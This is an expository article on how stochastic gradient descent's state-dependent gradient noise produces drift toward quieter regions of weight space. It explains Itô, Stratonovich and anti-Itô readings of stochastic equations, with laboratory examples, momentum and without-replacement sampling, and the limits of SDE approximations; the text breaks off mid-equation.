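# Noise-induced drift and the solutions that stochastic gradient descent prefers

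## Uneven noise and the three ways to read a stochastic equation

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means looking for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from matching. At each step, SGD takes a new small, random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction.

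A large network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its examples, so many weight settings fit them equally well. For instance, if a unit passes positive signals on unchanged and blocks negative ones, doubling the weight leading into it and halving the weight leading out doesn't change what the network computes. As Huang and Deng (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, the lowest points of the loss typically form connected sets rather than isolated points, and redundancies of this kind are one reason. Such a set is called a manifold of minimisers. Some of its points compute the same function, while others agree on the training examples but differ on other inputs. Where training ends therefore matters a good deal, but the loss is the same across the whole set, so it can't distinguish between them.

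Part of SGD's preference among solutions does not come from randomness. Suppose a model has two weights and fits its only example whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. The gradient is always perpendicular to this line of solutions, so descent from the origin ends at (1, 1) rather than at another solution such as (2, 0). *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews the general result that, in linear regression, SGD from the origin converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, as does gradient descent on the full data. A preference that comes from the training procedure rather than the loss is called an implicit bias.

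It is harder to establish whether the randomness of the batches adds a further bias. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, treat it as unclear whether the noise shapes the outcome or is only a side effect of using less computation. The noise can shape the outcome in small examples. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a two-dimensional landscape with one minimum that performs well on new data and a spurious one that is deeper and broader on the training data. SGD nevertheless settled in the better minimum, where the gradient varies less from one sample to another, so the effect of the noise outweighed the difference in training loss. For minimisers with equal loss, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that SGD favours those at which batch gradients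 fluctuate least, and that this bias disappears when every step uses all the data.

How can noise that averages to zero steer anything? The explanation starts from the fact that its strength changes from place to place.

### From batches to a stochastic equation

Write θ for the list of all weights, L(θ) for the loss averaged over all the data, η for the learning rate (which sets the step size) and B for the number of examples in a batch. One step of SGD is

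θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η gₖ, with gₖ = ∇L(θₖ) + ξₖ.

Here gₖ is the gradient on the batch at step k, ∇L is the gradient on all the data, and the gradient noise ξₖ is the difference between them. Because the batch is chosen at random, ξₖ has mean zero. The covariance matrix Σ(θ) describes how much single-example gradients vary around ∇L, in each weight and jointly across weights. Averaging over B independent examples reduces this covariance to Σ(θ)/B.

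A model with one weight shows why Σ depends on θ. The model's output is wx, the correct answer is sx, the inputs x are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient on one example is then −x²(s − w), and its variance over examples is 2(s − w)². Far from the target, the gradient varies widely between examples. At w = s, it is zero for every example, so there is no noise. If the training answers contain random errors of variance v (label noise), the variance becomes 2(s − w)² + v, which never falls to zero. Corlouer and colleagues derived the same two-part structure for deep linear networks, which consist only of matrix multiplications. One part of the covariance comes from the remaining error and vanishes at a perfect fit, and the other comes from label noise.

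To get from separate steps to a continuous equation, let each step last a time η, so that k steps take a time t = ηk. The average movement in one step is −η∇L, which is −∇L per unit of time. The random movement in one step is −ηξₖ, with covariance η²Σ/B, or (η/B)Σ per unit of time. For small η the weights therefore approximately follow a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation of motion with a deterministic part and a random part:

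dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) σ(θ) dW.

The matrix σ(θ) is a square root of the covariance (σσᵀ = Σ), and dW is a small increment of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. With time measured this way, the learning rate appears only in the random part. As *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) points out, the learning rate controls how far the weights stray from the noiseless path but not how fast they move along it.

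Physicists call noise multiplicative when its strength depends on the current state of the system, and additive when its strength is constant. *Dynamical systems with multiplicative noise* (Volpe and Wehr, 2015) gives the example of a microscopic particle in water, whose random motion weakens close to a wall. SGD's noise is multiplicative because σ(θ) in the equation above depends on θ, and this makes the equation ambiguous in a way it would not be if the noise were additive.

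### Brownian motion and the flow of probability

Brownian motion W starts at zero. Its change over any time interval is normally distributed with mean zero and variance equal to the interval's length, and changes over non-overlapping intervals are independent. A particle that diffuses along a line with no force on it obeys dx = √(2D) dW, where the diffusion coefficient D measures how quickly it diffuses. If D is constant, the mean squared displacement after time t is 2Dt. In the one-weight model, matching terms gives D = ηΣ/(2B), so D is proportional to the learning rate η and inversely proportional to the batch size B.

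Nobody can predict a single path, but the probability density p(x, t) of finding the particle near x at time t evolves in a completely regular way. Probability can move about but cannot appear or vanish, so the density at a point changes only through what flows in and out. For constant D,

∂p/∂t = −∂J/∂x, with J = f p − D ∂p/∂x.

This is the Fokker–Planck equation in one dimension, where J is the flow of probability. The first term of J is transport by the drift f, the deterministic velocity, which for SGD is the negative of the loss's slope. The second term is there because any random motion tends to carry probability from crowded places to sparse ones.

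Najafi (2022), in *Ito or Stratonovich*, asks whether the second term should remain D ∂p/∂x or become ∂(Dp)/∂x when D depends on x. The two expressions are identical when D is constant. When D varies, they differ by p times D′, the slope of D, which is the same term that a drift of size D′ would add to the flow. Two modellers who agree on D(x) and agree that no force acts can therefore write equations that describe different motions.

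### Where in the step to measure the noise

The ambiguity has its root in a single time step. Following Volpe and Wehr, replace the Brownian increment over a short time Δt by a coin toss, +√Δt or −√Δt. The particle moves by

Δx = ± σ(x + aΔx) √Δt.

The number a specifies whether to evaluate the noise strength σ at the start (a = 0), middle (a = 1/2) or end (a = 1) of the step.

Suppose σ(x) = x, so that the noise grows to the right, and the particle takes a step of Δt = 0.01 from x = 1. If the noise strength is taken at the start of the step, the particle lands on 1.1 or 0.9, and the average is 1. If it is taken at the midpoint, the particle lands on 1.1053 or 0.9048, and the average is 1.005. If it is taken at the end, the particle lands on 1.1111 or 0.9091, and the average is 1.0101. The midpoint and end rules therefore push the particle toward the noisier side on average, even though the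 coin is fair.

The general formula takes two lines. For a small step, σ(x + aΔx) ≈ σ + aσ′Δx, where σ′ is the slope of σ, and Δx is itself roughly ±σ√Δt. Multiply by the coin toss ±√Δt: the two signs always agree, so their product is always positive, and what remains is

Δx ≈ aσσ′ Δt ± σ√Δt.

The term aσσ′ is the noise-induced drift. Smaller steps do not remove it, because each step contributes an amount proportional to Δt and a unit of time contains 1/Δt steps. A smooth path moves by an amount of order Δt in one step, so the corresponding correction vanishes as the steps shrink. A Brownian path moves by an amount of order √Δt, which is large enough for the correction to remain. *Itô and Stratonovich; a guide for the perplexed* (Smith, 2022) illustrates this with the integral of Brownian motion against its own increments from time 0 to T, whose expected value can be anything between 0 and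 T, depending on where in each step the path is evaluated.

Each choice is a reading of the SDE, and the three common ones carry the names of their inventors. Kiyosi Itô took the start of the step and Ruslan Stratonovich the midpoint. The end-of-step rule goes by Hänggi–Klimontovich, isothermal or anti-Itô. Translating between them requires one rule. An SDE with drift f in reading a describes the same motion as an SDE with the same σ in reading b and drift

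f + (a − b)σσ′.

With σ = √(2D), the product σσ′ equals D′. A Stratonovich equation rewritten in Itô's form therefore has an additional drift of D′/2, and an anti-Itô equation has one of D′. With many weights, the same reasoning applies, but the extra term becomes a sum over derivatives of the entries of the matrix σ.

The choice between the Itô and Stratonovich readings is largely a matter of convenience. In Itô's reading the noise term has mean zero however σ varies, which simplifies proofs, but, as Smith explains, the ordinary chain rule no longer holds. If x follows an Itô equation and y = g(x), then y acquires an extra drift of ½σ²g″, where g″ is the second derivative of g. For plain Brownian motion and y = x², the extra drift is 1, so the square of a random walker's position grows steadily on average even though the walker's mean position stays fixed. Stratonovich's reading keeps the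 ordinary chain rule, but its noise term need not have mean zero.

### A box with a quiet half and a noisy half

Suppose the particle lives in a closed box with reflecting walls, and wait until the density has stopped changing. In one dimension nothing can then flow through any point, because the walls block all flow at the ends. For an Itô equation with drift f this means f p = d(Dp)/dx, and solving for p gives

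p ∝ (1/D) exp(∫ f/D dx).

If D is constant and f is minus the slope of a loss L, this is the Boltzmann distribution, p ∝ exp(−L/D), where D acts as the temperature. Points of equal loss then have equal density, so uniform noise doesn't favor one over another. A varying D changes both factors. In a network with many weights, probability can also circulate in loops without changing the density, and the simple formula may not hold.

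With no force, the only drift left in Itô's form is the noise-induced one, f = aD′. The integral of aD′/D is a ln D, and the formula collapses to

p ∝ D^(a−1).

Pacheco-Pozo, Balcerek and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin equation in heterogeneous landscapes*, obtain the same law for a particle in a box whose two halves have different diffusion coefficients. Let D = 1 in the left half and D = 4 in the right, with a thin, smooth ramp between them. Ignoring the ramp's width, the law gives these shares of time:

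| Reading | Noise strength taken at | Extra drift in Itô form | Resting density | Time in the left half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itô (a = 0) | start of step | none | ∝ 1/D | 80% |
| Stratonovich (a = 1/2) | middle | D′/2 | ∝ 1/√D | 67% |
| anti-Itô (a = 1) | end | D′ | uniform | 50% |

D is constant within each half, so D′ is zero there and the three equations are identical. They differ only in the ramp. Making the ramp thinner does not weaken the push, because D′ is inversely proportional to the ramp's width.

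The Itô figure matters most for SGD, and it arises without any drift. The particle diffuses four times as fast in the noisy right half, so it leaves that half four times sooner and spends 80% of its time in the quiet half. The anti-Itô drift toward the noisy side is just strong enough to cancel this effect, and the Stratonovich drift is half as strong. Volpe and Wehr simulated all three rules between reflecting walls. Under the midpoint (Stratonovich) rule, the density first drifted toward the noisier states but still ended up concentrated in the quiet ones. The direction of the noise-induced drift is therefore a poor guide to where the particle will end up.

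An experimenter who saw only the resting positions might infer a force toward the quiet side. Pacheco-Pozo and colleagues calculate the energy landscape that would produce the same density, which is (1 − a) ln D in units of thermal energy. For the Itô box, this landscape would put the noisy half higher by ln 4, or about 1.4 units, although the two halves actually have the same energy.

### The reading is part of the model

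The description of the box so far doesn't determine which of the three percentages is correct. Tupper and Yang (2012), in *A Paradox of State-Dependent Diffusion and How to Resolve It*, set up the problem with a diffusion coefficient D twice as large on the right as on the left. One argument is that the particle has equally many places to be on each side, so it should spend equal time on each. Another is that it leaves the right side sooner, where it diffuses faster, so it should spend half as much time there as on the left. They tested both arguments on a deterministic system, in which a point particle moves at constant speed and bounces off fixed, randomly placed discs. At large scales the particle's path looks like diffusion, and the size and density of the discs determine D.

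In one arrangement the discs left half the area free on each side, but those on the right had twice the radius. The particle spent 0.99 times as long on the right as on the left. In another arrangement the left side had small discs and 60% free area, the right side had large discs and 30% free area, and the ratio was 0.50. In both arrangements D was about twice as large on the right as on the left. Over a long run the particle divides its time in proportion to the free area, which cannot be determined from D alone. Tupper and Yang add that the equal split is more natural for this system, since the other split requires the free areas to match the diffusion coefficients in just the right way.

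Najafi works through a simpler mechanism that can produce all three cases. A bacterium swims in a straight line at speed v and turns in a random direction at rate α, which gives a diffusion coefficient of v²/α. There are several ways to make D four times larger in the right half of the box:

- Turn a quarter as often at the same speed. The resting density is uniform, as in the anti-Itô reading.
- Swim twice as fast with the same turning rate. The density goes as 1/v, so the bacterium spends 67% of its time on the left, as in Stratonovich's reading.
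- Swim four times as fast and turn four times as often, so that every run has the same length. The density again goes as 1/v, which now means 80% on the left, as in Itô's.

A function D(x) is thus an incomplete description of a system. The modeller must also specify either a reading and a drift or, as Tupper and Yang prefer, the resting density. Measurements can provide the missing information. In simulations of a protein moving between two liquids, Pacheco-Pozo and colleagues assumed Stratonovich's reading and then estimated the parameter a from the particles' positions alone, obtaining 0.49 ± 0.06 compared with the true value of 0.5.

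*Reversibility, covariance and coarse-graining for Langevin dynamics* (2025) states that an SDE can be rewritten from one reading into another by adjusting the drift. Tupper and Yang conclude that no value of a is the physically correct one, because each value, with a suitable drift, covers the same range of processes. It is a mistake, however, to change the reading without adjusting the drift.

Smith shows how easily this happens with a model of a population that grows at rate r under random shocks of strength γ, dN = rN dt + γN dW. If r = 0.05 and γ = 0.4, the typical population has a growth rate of r − γ²/2 = −0.03 in Itô's reading and dies out, but it grows at 0.05 in Stratonovich's. The predictions differ because r is the arithmetic average growth rate in Itô's equation and the geometric average in Stratonovich's. An ecologist who measures an arithmetic average of 0.05 must therefore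 enter −0.03 in the Stratonovich equation, and both versions then predict extinction.

The SGD algorithm determines which reading applies. It computes the batch gradient at the current weights and only then moves them. This is the start-of-step rule, so its SDE takes Itô's reading, with −∇L as the entire drift. Stratonovich's form can describe the same motion, but for a single weight the drift becomes −L′ − D′/2, where the second term is an explicit push toward lower noise.

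## Particles and circuits: noise-induced drift in the laboratory

The reading for SGD follows from the algorithm, but a particle in water or a voltage in a circuit has no algorithm to consult, so physicists have to infer the drift from measured motion or derive it from the forces at work. They have found all three common readings in experiments, each with its own physical cause.

### A sphere above a glass wall

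The diffusion coefficient D of a small sphere in water rises with distance from a wall, because a sphere close to the wall has to push water out of the way to approach it and draw water in to leave. Volpe and Wehr (2016), in *Effective drifts in dynamical systems with multiplicative noise*, credit Lançon and colleagues with the first direct observation of the drift this causes. Lançon's group confined spheres between a flat disk and a slightly curved lens. Over about three minutes, the spheres they tracked drifted toward the wider part of the gap, where diffusion is faster, but over a week or more they saw no build-up of spheres there.

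Volpe, Helden and colleagues (2010), in *Influence of Noise on Force Measurements*, examined how such a drift affects force measurements. They tracked a single sphere, 1.31 micrometres across, in water above a glass wall. (The paper gives this figure as the radius, but the weight the team later reported fits only if it is the diameter.) A laser beam reflected inside the glass produces a faint field in the water that weakens quickly with distance from the wall, so the sphere scatters more light the closer it comes. From this light the team measured the sphere's height to within nanometres, a thousand times a second for 200 minutes. Two forces act on the sphere. Its weight in water pulls it down with a constant 5.9 femtonewtons (a femtonewton is 10⁻¹⁵ newtons), and an electrostatic repulsion, negligible above 280 nanometres, pushes it away from the wall.

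The team measured the force at each height z in two ways. For the drift method, they took all the moments when the sphere was at z, averaged its velocity over the next few milliseconds and multiplied by the friction coefficient γ. For the equilibrium method, they used only the share of time p(z) that the sphere spent at each height, and inferred the force as kT d(ln p)/dz, where kT is the thermal energy. The two results would agree if D were constant, but near the wall they differed, even in sign.

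The discrepancy disappeared once the team allowed for a noise-induced drift. If F is the true force, the average velocity at a given height is

F/γ + aD′,

and the measurements fitted a = 1, the anti-Itô value. The extra term is not small. With a simple approximation for D near the wall, it amounts at a height of 380 nanometres to an upward force of about 7 femtonewtons, more than the sphere's weight. The drift method therefore shows the sphere being pushed gently upward at a height where the only real force pulls it down.

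Thermal equilibrium explains why a = 1. The water molecules that kick the sphere also slow it down, and in equilibrium the two effects are related by D = kT/γ. The resting density must then be the Boltzmann distribution exp(−U/kT), where U is the sphere's potential energy. D affects how quickly the sphere moves between heights but not how much time it spends at each. Adding a force changes the box's resting density from D^(a−1) to D^(a−1) exp(−U/kT), which matches the Boltzmann distribution only if a = 1.

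### The dispute over the sphere

Mannella and McClintock (2010), in *Comment on "Influence of Noise on Force Measurement"*, objected that the gap between the two measured forces reveals nothing about a. The drift method gives F + aγD′ and the equilibrium method gives F + (a − 1)γD′, so the difference is γD′ in every reading. They simulated the equation under Stratonovich's rule and found the same gap. At 380 nanometres, with the approximate figures above, the predictions in femtonewtons are:

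| Reading | Force from drift | Force from resting density | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itô (a = 0) | −5.9 | −12.9 | 7.0 |
| Stratonovich (a = 1/2) | −2.4 | −9.4 | 7.0 |
| anti-Itô (a = 1) | +1.1 | −5.9 | 7.0 |

Volpe and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Comment on "Influence of Noise on Force Measurements"*, accepted this point but answered that they had evidence beyond the difference. Above 280 nanometres the only force acting is the weight, which they knew beforehand. The force from the resting density equals −5.9 only in the last row, and that is what they had measured.

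This answer assumes that the true force F belongs in the equation for the height. Mannella and McClintock (2012) questioned this assumption in *Itô vs. Stratonovich*. They started from the fuller equation, which includes the sphere's mass and velocity. To first order in the time step, its solution doesn't depend on a. The parameter appears only when a modeller eliminates the velocity to get an equation for the height alone. Someone who then writes the drift as F/γ has already chosen a = 1, while someone who prefers Stratonovich's reading must write F/γ + D′/2. Mannella and McClintock regard a = 1 as a legitimate choice, but not as something an experiment could discover.

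Both sides arrive at the drift F/γ + D′ in Itô's form, so they predict the same motion, and the experiment supports that drift. They disagree over whether the result determines a, and Mannella and McClintock have the better argument. In their later review, Volpe and Wehr nearly concede the point. They write their equations in Itô's form with the extra drift explicit, and call the a = 1 description possible but not necessary.

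The drift is measurable, but it does not transport particles. Ronceray (2026), in *And yet it moves*, reanalysed a recording of another sphere above glass. At the sphere's most probable height, where no force acts, it drifted away from the wall at an average of 4 micrometres per minute. Played backwards, the recording shows the same upward drift, whereas an ordinary velocity would change sign. According to Ronceray, this happens because a particle found at a given place is, on average, returning to where it came from. In a model channel with no force and D rising toward one end, 82% of the particles released at the centre first leave by the high-D end, but 82% of those first arriving at the centre also came from that end. The two flows cancel, which is why Lançon's spheres could drift for minutes without piling up. The argument holds only at equilibrium; in other conditions, noise-induced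 drifts can produce net currents.

### The same equation on a computer and in a circuit

In the water, one set of molecules supplies both the noise and the friction. An electrical circuit can take its noise from an outside source, and then nothing ties the two together. Smythe, Moss and colleagues (1983), in *Ito versus Stratonovich revisited*, used such a circuit to study an equation from a model in genetics. In its symmetric case it reads

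dX = (½ − X) dt + σX(1 − X) dW,

where σ is a constant that sets the overall noise level. The first term pulls X toward ½. The noise is strongest at ½ and vanishes at 0 and 1. When σ is small, X spends most of its time near ½. When σ is large enough, X lingers in the quiet regions on either side and the resting density splits into two peaks. The split comes at σ = √2 in Itô's reading. In Stratonovich's it comes only at σ = 2, because the noise-induced drift pushes X back toward the noisy middle.

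The team first solved the equation on a digital computer in steps of 0.05, using the noise strength at the start of each step. The density split into two peaks at about σ = √2, as expected under Itô's reading. They then built an analogue circuit that followed the equation, with amplifiers to add and integrate voltages, multipliers to form the products, and a noise generator as the input. A computer only recorded how often the voltage X took each value, typically adding up 2,048 records of 4,096 points each. At σ = 2 the measured density was flat across the middle, as in Stratonovich's calculation, while Itô's calculation gives two distinct peaks. The circuit was accurate to about 4%, so its errors can't account for the difference between √2 and 2.

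Unlike the computer's noise, the circuit's noise is correlated in time. A real generator's voltage can't jump instantly to an unrelated value, and the time over which it stays similar is called its correlation time. While the noise voltage is positive, it raises X, which changes the noise strength before the voltage changes sign. The effective noise strength is therefore its average over the change in X.

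A simple case shows that this average matches the midpoint rule. Suppose smooth noise multiplies x itself, so that ordinary calculus applies and x grows by the exponential of the accumulated noise. Starting from x = 1, accumulated noise of +0.1 or −0.1 leads to 1.105 or 0.905. The average is 1.005, which the midpoint rule also gave for a coin-toss step of the same size. Volpe and Wehr explain the circuit by citing the Wong–Zakai theorem, which covers the general case. If smooth noise with a symmetric correlation replaces Brownian motion, the limit is the Stratonovich equation as the noise's correlation time shrinks to zero. The experimental result also stayed the same when the team varied the generator's upper cutoff frequency from 60 to 1,500 hertz.

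Smythe and colleagues compared a step-by-step rule with a continuous noise that has memory, and each gave the result that its mechanism implies. Their conclusion that Stratonovich's results "accurately describe what actually happens in nature" is therefore too broad.

### A delay in the feedback

A circuit can also depart from the Stratonovich interpretation while remaining continuous. Pesce, McDaniel and colleagues (2013), in *Stratonovich-to-Itô transition in noisy systems with multiplicative feedback*, drove a resistor and a capacitor with a noisy voltage and used the output to control the strength of the noise. The feedback multiplied the noise by a factor that rose from 0.2 at an output of −80 millivolts to 1 at 160 millivolts. Without feedback, the average of 1,000 runs settled at 0 millivolts, where the circuit's restoring force vanishes. With feedback and a noise correlation time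 of 1.1 microseconds, it settled at 50 millivolts, where the noise is stronger, although the restoring force had not changed.

The team then shortened the correlation time to 0.6, 0.2 and finally 0.1 microseconds. By the Wong–Zakai theorem, one would expect the circuit to follow Stratonovich's reading more closely. Instead the resting voltage slid back toward zero and the noise-induced drift faded away, as in Itô's reading. The cause was a delay of 0.4 microseconds in the feedback, which had hardly mattered while the noise changed more slowly. To check this, they fixed the correlation time at 0.4 microseconds and lengthened the delay from 0.9 to 5.4 microseconds, and the drift faded in the same way. With δ for the delay and τ for the correlation time, their formula is

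a = 0.5 / (1 + δ/τ).

The parameter a falls from 0.5 with no delay toward 0 as the delay grows. The experiments covered ratios δ/τ from about 0.4 to 13.5, for which the formula gives values of a from 0.37 to 0.03. The paper describes the 1.1-microsecond case as Stratonovich's, with a = 0.5, which is somewhat higher than the formula gives.

The delay works by breaking the link between the sign of the noise and the change in its strength. A positive voltage still raises the output, but the noise strength responds only after a time δ. If δ is much longer than τ, the noise has by then taken a new value unrelated to the old one, and the larger strength amplifies pushes in both directions equally. Hottovy, McDaniel and Wehr (2015), in *A Small Delay and Correlation Time Limit of Stochastic Differential Delay Equations*, made this precise. Pesce's formula rests on an approximation for short delays.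 Without it, and for noise whose correlation decays exponentially, they proved that

a = ½ exp(−δ/τ).

The exponential is the correlation between the noise now and the noise one delay earlier, so a is half that correlation. When δ equals τ, a is 0.18, compared with 0.25 from the earlier formula.

Before this experiment, Mannella and McClintock had summed up the consensus of the 1980s in a rule of thumb that Stratonovich's reading should apply to typical continuous physical systems, and Itô's to intrinsically discontinuous ones such as stock exchanges or biological populations. Pesce's circuit is continuous but still ends up close to Itô's reading. To choose between the readings, one therefore has to know how late the noise strength responds as well as whether the system is continuous.

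Changing the delay in a system's response can reverse where it spends most of its time. Volpe and Wehr describe a robot that turns at random and slows down in bright light. Its steady-state density is proportional to 1/u^(1+δ/τ), where u is its speed, δ is the delay in its response to the light, and τ is the time over which its direction changes. Without a delay, the robot gathers where it is slow, and a positive delay strengthens this tendency. A negative delay means that the robot anticipates the light. If it does so by more than τ, the exponent changes sign and the robot gathers where it is fast.

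### Inertia and friction

Mass also delays a particle's response to noise. A random kick changes the particle's velocity at once, but its position shifts only over the time the velocity takes to die away. This inertial time is roughly the mass divided by the friction coefficient. If it is much longer than the noise's correlation time, the particle has barely moved before the noise changes sign, so the relevant noise strength is the one at the start of the move. With constant friction, the result is Itô's reading. *Analysis of White Noise Limits for Stochastic Systems* proves that as both times go to zero, the limit is Itô's equation if the correlation time vanishes faster, Stratonovich's if the inertial time does, and neither if the two stay comparable.

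How does the sphere in water, which also has mass, come to have an anti-Itô drift? The difference is that its friction varies. A particle coasting toward lower friction travels further before it stops than one coasting toward higher friction, so on average it ends up displaced toward lower friction. Hottovy, Wehr and Volpe (2011), in *Noise-induced drift in stochastic differential equations with arbitrary friction and diffusion*, calculated the drift that remains as the mass goes to zero:

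−s²γ′/(2γ³),

where s is the strength of the random force and γ′ the slope of the friction coefficient. With constant friction this is zero. In thermal equilibrium s² = 2kTγ, and the expression becomes −kTγ′/γ², which is exactly D′.

More generally, if γ is proportional to s^λ, the drift corresponds to a = λ/(2(λ − 1)). This gives a = 0 for constant friction (λ = 0) and a = 1 for thermal equilibrium (λ = 2). For λ = 4/3 it gives a = 2, which would mean taking the noise strength from beyond the end of the step. At λ = 1, no value of a describes the drift. The noise in the equation for position then has constant strength, so changing a adds no drift, but the particle still drifts toward lower friction.

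The microscopic process thus determines the drift. It also determines which reading of the stochastic equation is correct, if any reading can express that drift. Finding the drift requires knowing how long the noise keeps its sign, how soon its strength responds to the system's movement, and whether friction changes as the system moves.

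## Why SGD takes the Itô reading, and when the equation fails

In SGD the microscopic process is a computer program, and it follows the Itô reading because it computes each batch gradient before it moves the weights. It also draws each batch independently of the current weights θ, so the average step is exactly −η∇L(θ) for any learning rate η, however unevenly the noise is spread.

The one-weight model shows how the update rule would have to change for another reading to apply. Let u = w − s be the distance from the target. Without label noise, one step on a single example x gives u′ = (1 − ηx²)u. Since x² averages 1, the mean step is −ηu. Stratonovich's reading with the same drift would add η²u per step, which at η = 0.1 would make the average step toward the target 10% too small. If the program instead used each batch's gradient at the point where the step ends, the update would be u′ =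 u/(1 + ηx²), with a mean step of −ηu + 3η²u to second order in η. Of the 3η²u, η²u would be present even if x² were always 1, and the other 2η²u is exactly the anti-Itô drift D′.

### Momentum

Most training programs add momentum, which moves the weights along a fading sum of past gradients g:

m′ = μm + g, θ′ = θ − ηm′.

The constant μ, often 0.9, acts like inertia with constant friction. A push lasts for about 1/(1 − μ) steps, while the noise in one batch is independent of the noise in the next. For a particle, inertia that outlasts the noise leads to Itô's reading, and the same should hold here. A change of variable confirms it. Let y = θ − ημm/(1 − μ), the point where the weights would coast to a halt if no more gradients arrived. Substituting the two update rules gives

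y′ = y − (η/(1 − μ)) g.

So y takes ordinary SGD steps with a learning rate 1/(1 − μ) times larger. The program still fixes the weights before it draws the batch, and the noise still has mean zero. (Adam, a popular optimizer that also rescales each weight's step, has SDEs of its own.)

### One pass through the data at a time

Sampling without replacement changes the argument. Most programs shuffle the data and use every example once in each pass, or epoch. Within an epoch, the remaining examples and the current weights θ both depend on which examples have already been used, so the next batch is no longer independent of θ.

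Suppose a training set has two examples with losses +θ²/2 and −θ²/2. The total loss is flat, and the two gradients are θ and −θ. If SGD draws without replacement, it uses each example once per epoch. With η = 0.1 and a start at θ = 1, using the first example and then the second takes θ to 0.9 and then 0.99. The reverse order takes it to 1.1 and then also to 0.99. With independent draws, SGD may also use the same example twice, which leads to 0.81 or 1.21, and the average over all four cases is exactly 1. Drawing without replacement therefore removes the random spread and leaves a steady push toward θ = 0, where the gradient noise vanishes. For one weight and many examples, the same calculation gives an extra drift of −D′/2 in Itô's form, provided the weight moves little within an epoch. This drift is as large as the Stratonovich correction but has the opposite sign.

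It is unclear how much this push matters in practice. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, trained an image classifier with both kinds of sampling and found almost no difference in accuracy. They suggest that randomly altering the images and using batch normalization, which makes each example's loss depend on the rest of its batch, prevent exact cancellation over an epoch. Similar accuracy is also weak evidence that both kinds of sampling led to the same weights.

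*Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (Perko, 2025) replaces Brownian motion with "epoched Brownian motion", a noise that fits sampling without replacement. Its path can differ from epoch to epoch, but its total displacement over an epoch is always the same because every epoch uses the same examples. Itô's integral can't handle this repetition, so Perko uses Young's integral, which works path by path but requires the factor multiplying the noise to vary smoothly.

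Perko applies the equation to strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses with a learning rate that falls as t^(−β), for β between 0 and 1. The solution converges to a single point that depends on the training sample, and its distance from that point shrinks at least as fast as √(ln t)/t^β. In linear regression, this point has the same mean and covariance as the least-squares fit to the finite dataset. An SDE with fresh noise would instead approach the best fit to unlimited data. But Perko assumes additive noise, for which D′ is zero, so the equation can't reproduce the push toward quiet regions in the two-example case.

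### What the equation guarantees

For independent batches, the standard justification of the SDE is a weak approximation, which means that it matches averages rather than individual paths. Let θₖ be the weights after k steps of SGD, Θ(t) the solution of the SDE, and g any smooth function of the weights that grows no faster than a polynomial. The approximation has order α if

|E g(θₖ) − E g(Θ(kη))| ≤ C η^α for all k up to T/η,

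where C may depend on g and on the time horizon T but not on η. The Itô equation for SGD has order 1, so halving the learning rate halves the bound on the error.

This result is weaker than it may seem. Li and colleagues point out that gradient flow, the same equation without the noise, also has order 1. The noise changes averages by an amount proportional to η, and the bound allows an error of that size. Wherever the theorem gives a tight bound, SGD and full-data gradient descent should therefore perform equally well. But in one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SGD reached 89.4% accuracy and full-data descent 75.5%, so practical learning rates seem to lie outside the range the theorem covers.

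The noise term improves predictions of individual paths. Fontaine, De Bortoli and Durmus (2020), in *Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart*, matched the random draws of SGD to the Brownian motion in the SDE and bounded the distance between the two paths. For a constant learning rate η and batch size B, the bound is proportional to √η/B + η, apart from a logarithmic factor. The SDE reaches an error of order η with a batch size of order 1/√η, while gradient flow needs a batch size of order 1/η for the same accuracy. If η = 0.01 and constants are ignored, these batch sizes are 10 and 100. Larger batches make the SDE more accurate because an average over many examples is closer to a normal distribution.

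Both kinds of bound hold only up to a fixed time T. In the worst case, according to Li and colleagues, η must be exponentially small in T. This seriously limits their use for determining which solution SGD prefers. Along a manifold of minimisers the gradient of the loss is zero, and the gradient noise moves the weights by a distance of order η per step. Because these movements are independent, k steps cover a distance of about η√k, and it takes about 1/η² steps to travel a distance of order 1. Noise-induced drifts are of order η² per step, so they also need about 1/η² steps to travel that far.

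With η = 0.01 and T = 10, the theorem covers 1,000 steps, but selection takes about 10,000. A smaller learning rate widens the gap, because the number of steps covered grows only as 1/η, more slowly than the number selection takes. The SDE may still be accurate throughout selection, but showing this requires a separate proof or an experiment.

### A test on image networks

Simulating the SDE for a real network would require the full gradient and the noise covariance at every tiny time step. Li and colleagues found a cheaper way, which they call SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient). Choose a whole number l. At each step, draw two independent batches, combine their losses with the weights

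(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2,

and take a step with learning rate η/l. For l = 5, this means twice the first loss minus the second. The two weights add up to 1, so the mean gradient stays the same, while the noise covariance grows by a factor of l. Together, l of these small steps have the same mean displacement and, to leading order, the same covariance as one step of SGD.

With l = 1, SVAG is ordinary SGD. As l grows, SVAG converges to the Itô SDE with a weak error proportional to 1/l, while η stays at the value used in practice. Anyone can test the SDE by increasing l and checking whether training changes.

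The team did this with two standard types of image classifier, PreResNet and VGG, mostly with batches of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.8. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy curves settled quickly as l grew and stayed close to those of SGD, with or without normalization layers and under several learning-rate schedules. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the SDE failed to match SGD for networks with group normalization, and larger values of l improved their accuracy. In a separate experiment, the team replaced the batch noise with normally distributed noise of the same covariance and got an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for SGD.

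These experiments support the SDE as a model of how accuracy develops in such networks. They don't establish that SGD and the SDE reach the same minimiser, because two networks can be equally accurate with quite different weights.

### The missing squared gradient

At larger learning rates the SDE fails for a reason that is visible in a single step. The average of the squared step, written as a matrix, is

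η² (Σ/B + ∇L ∇Lᵀ).

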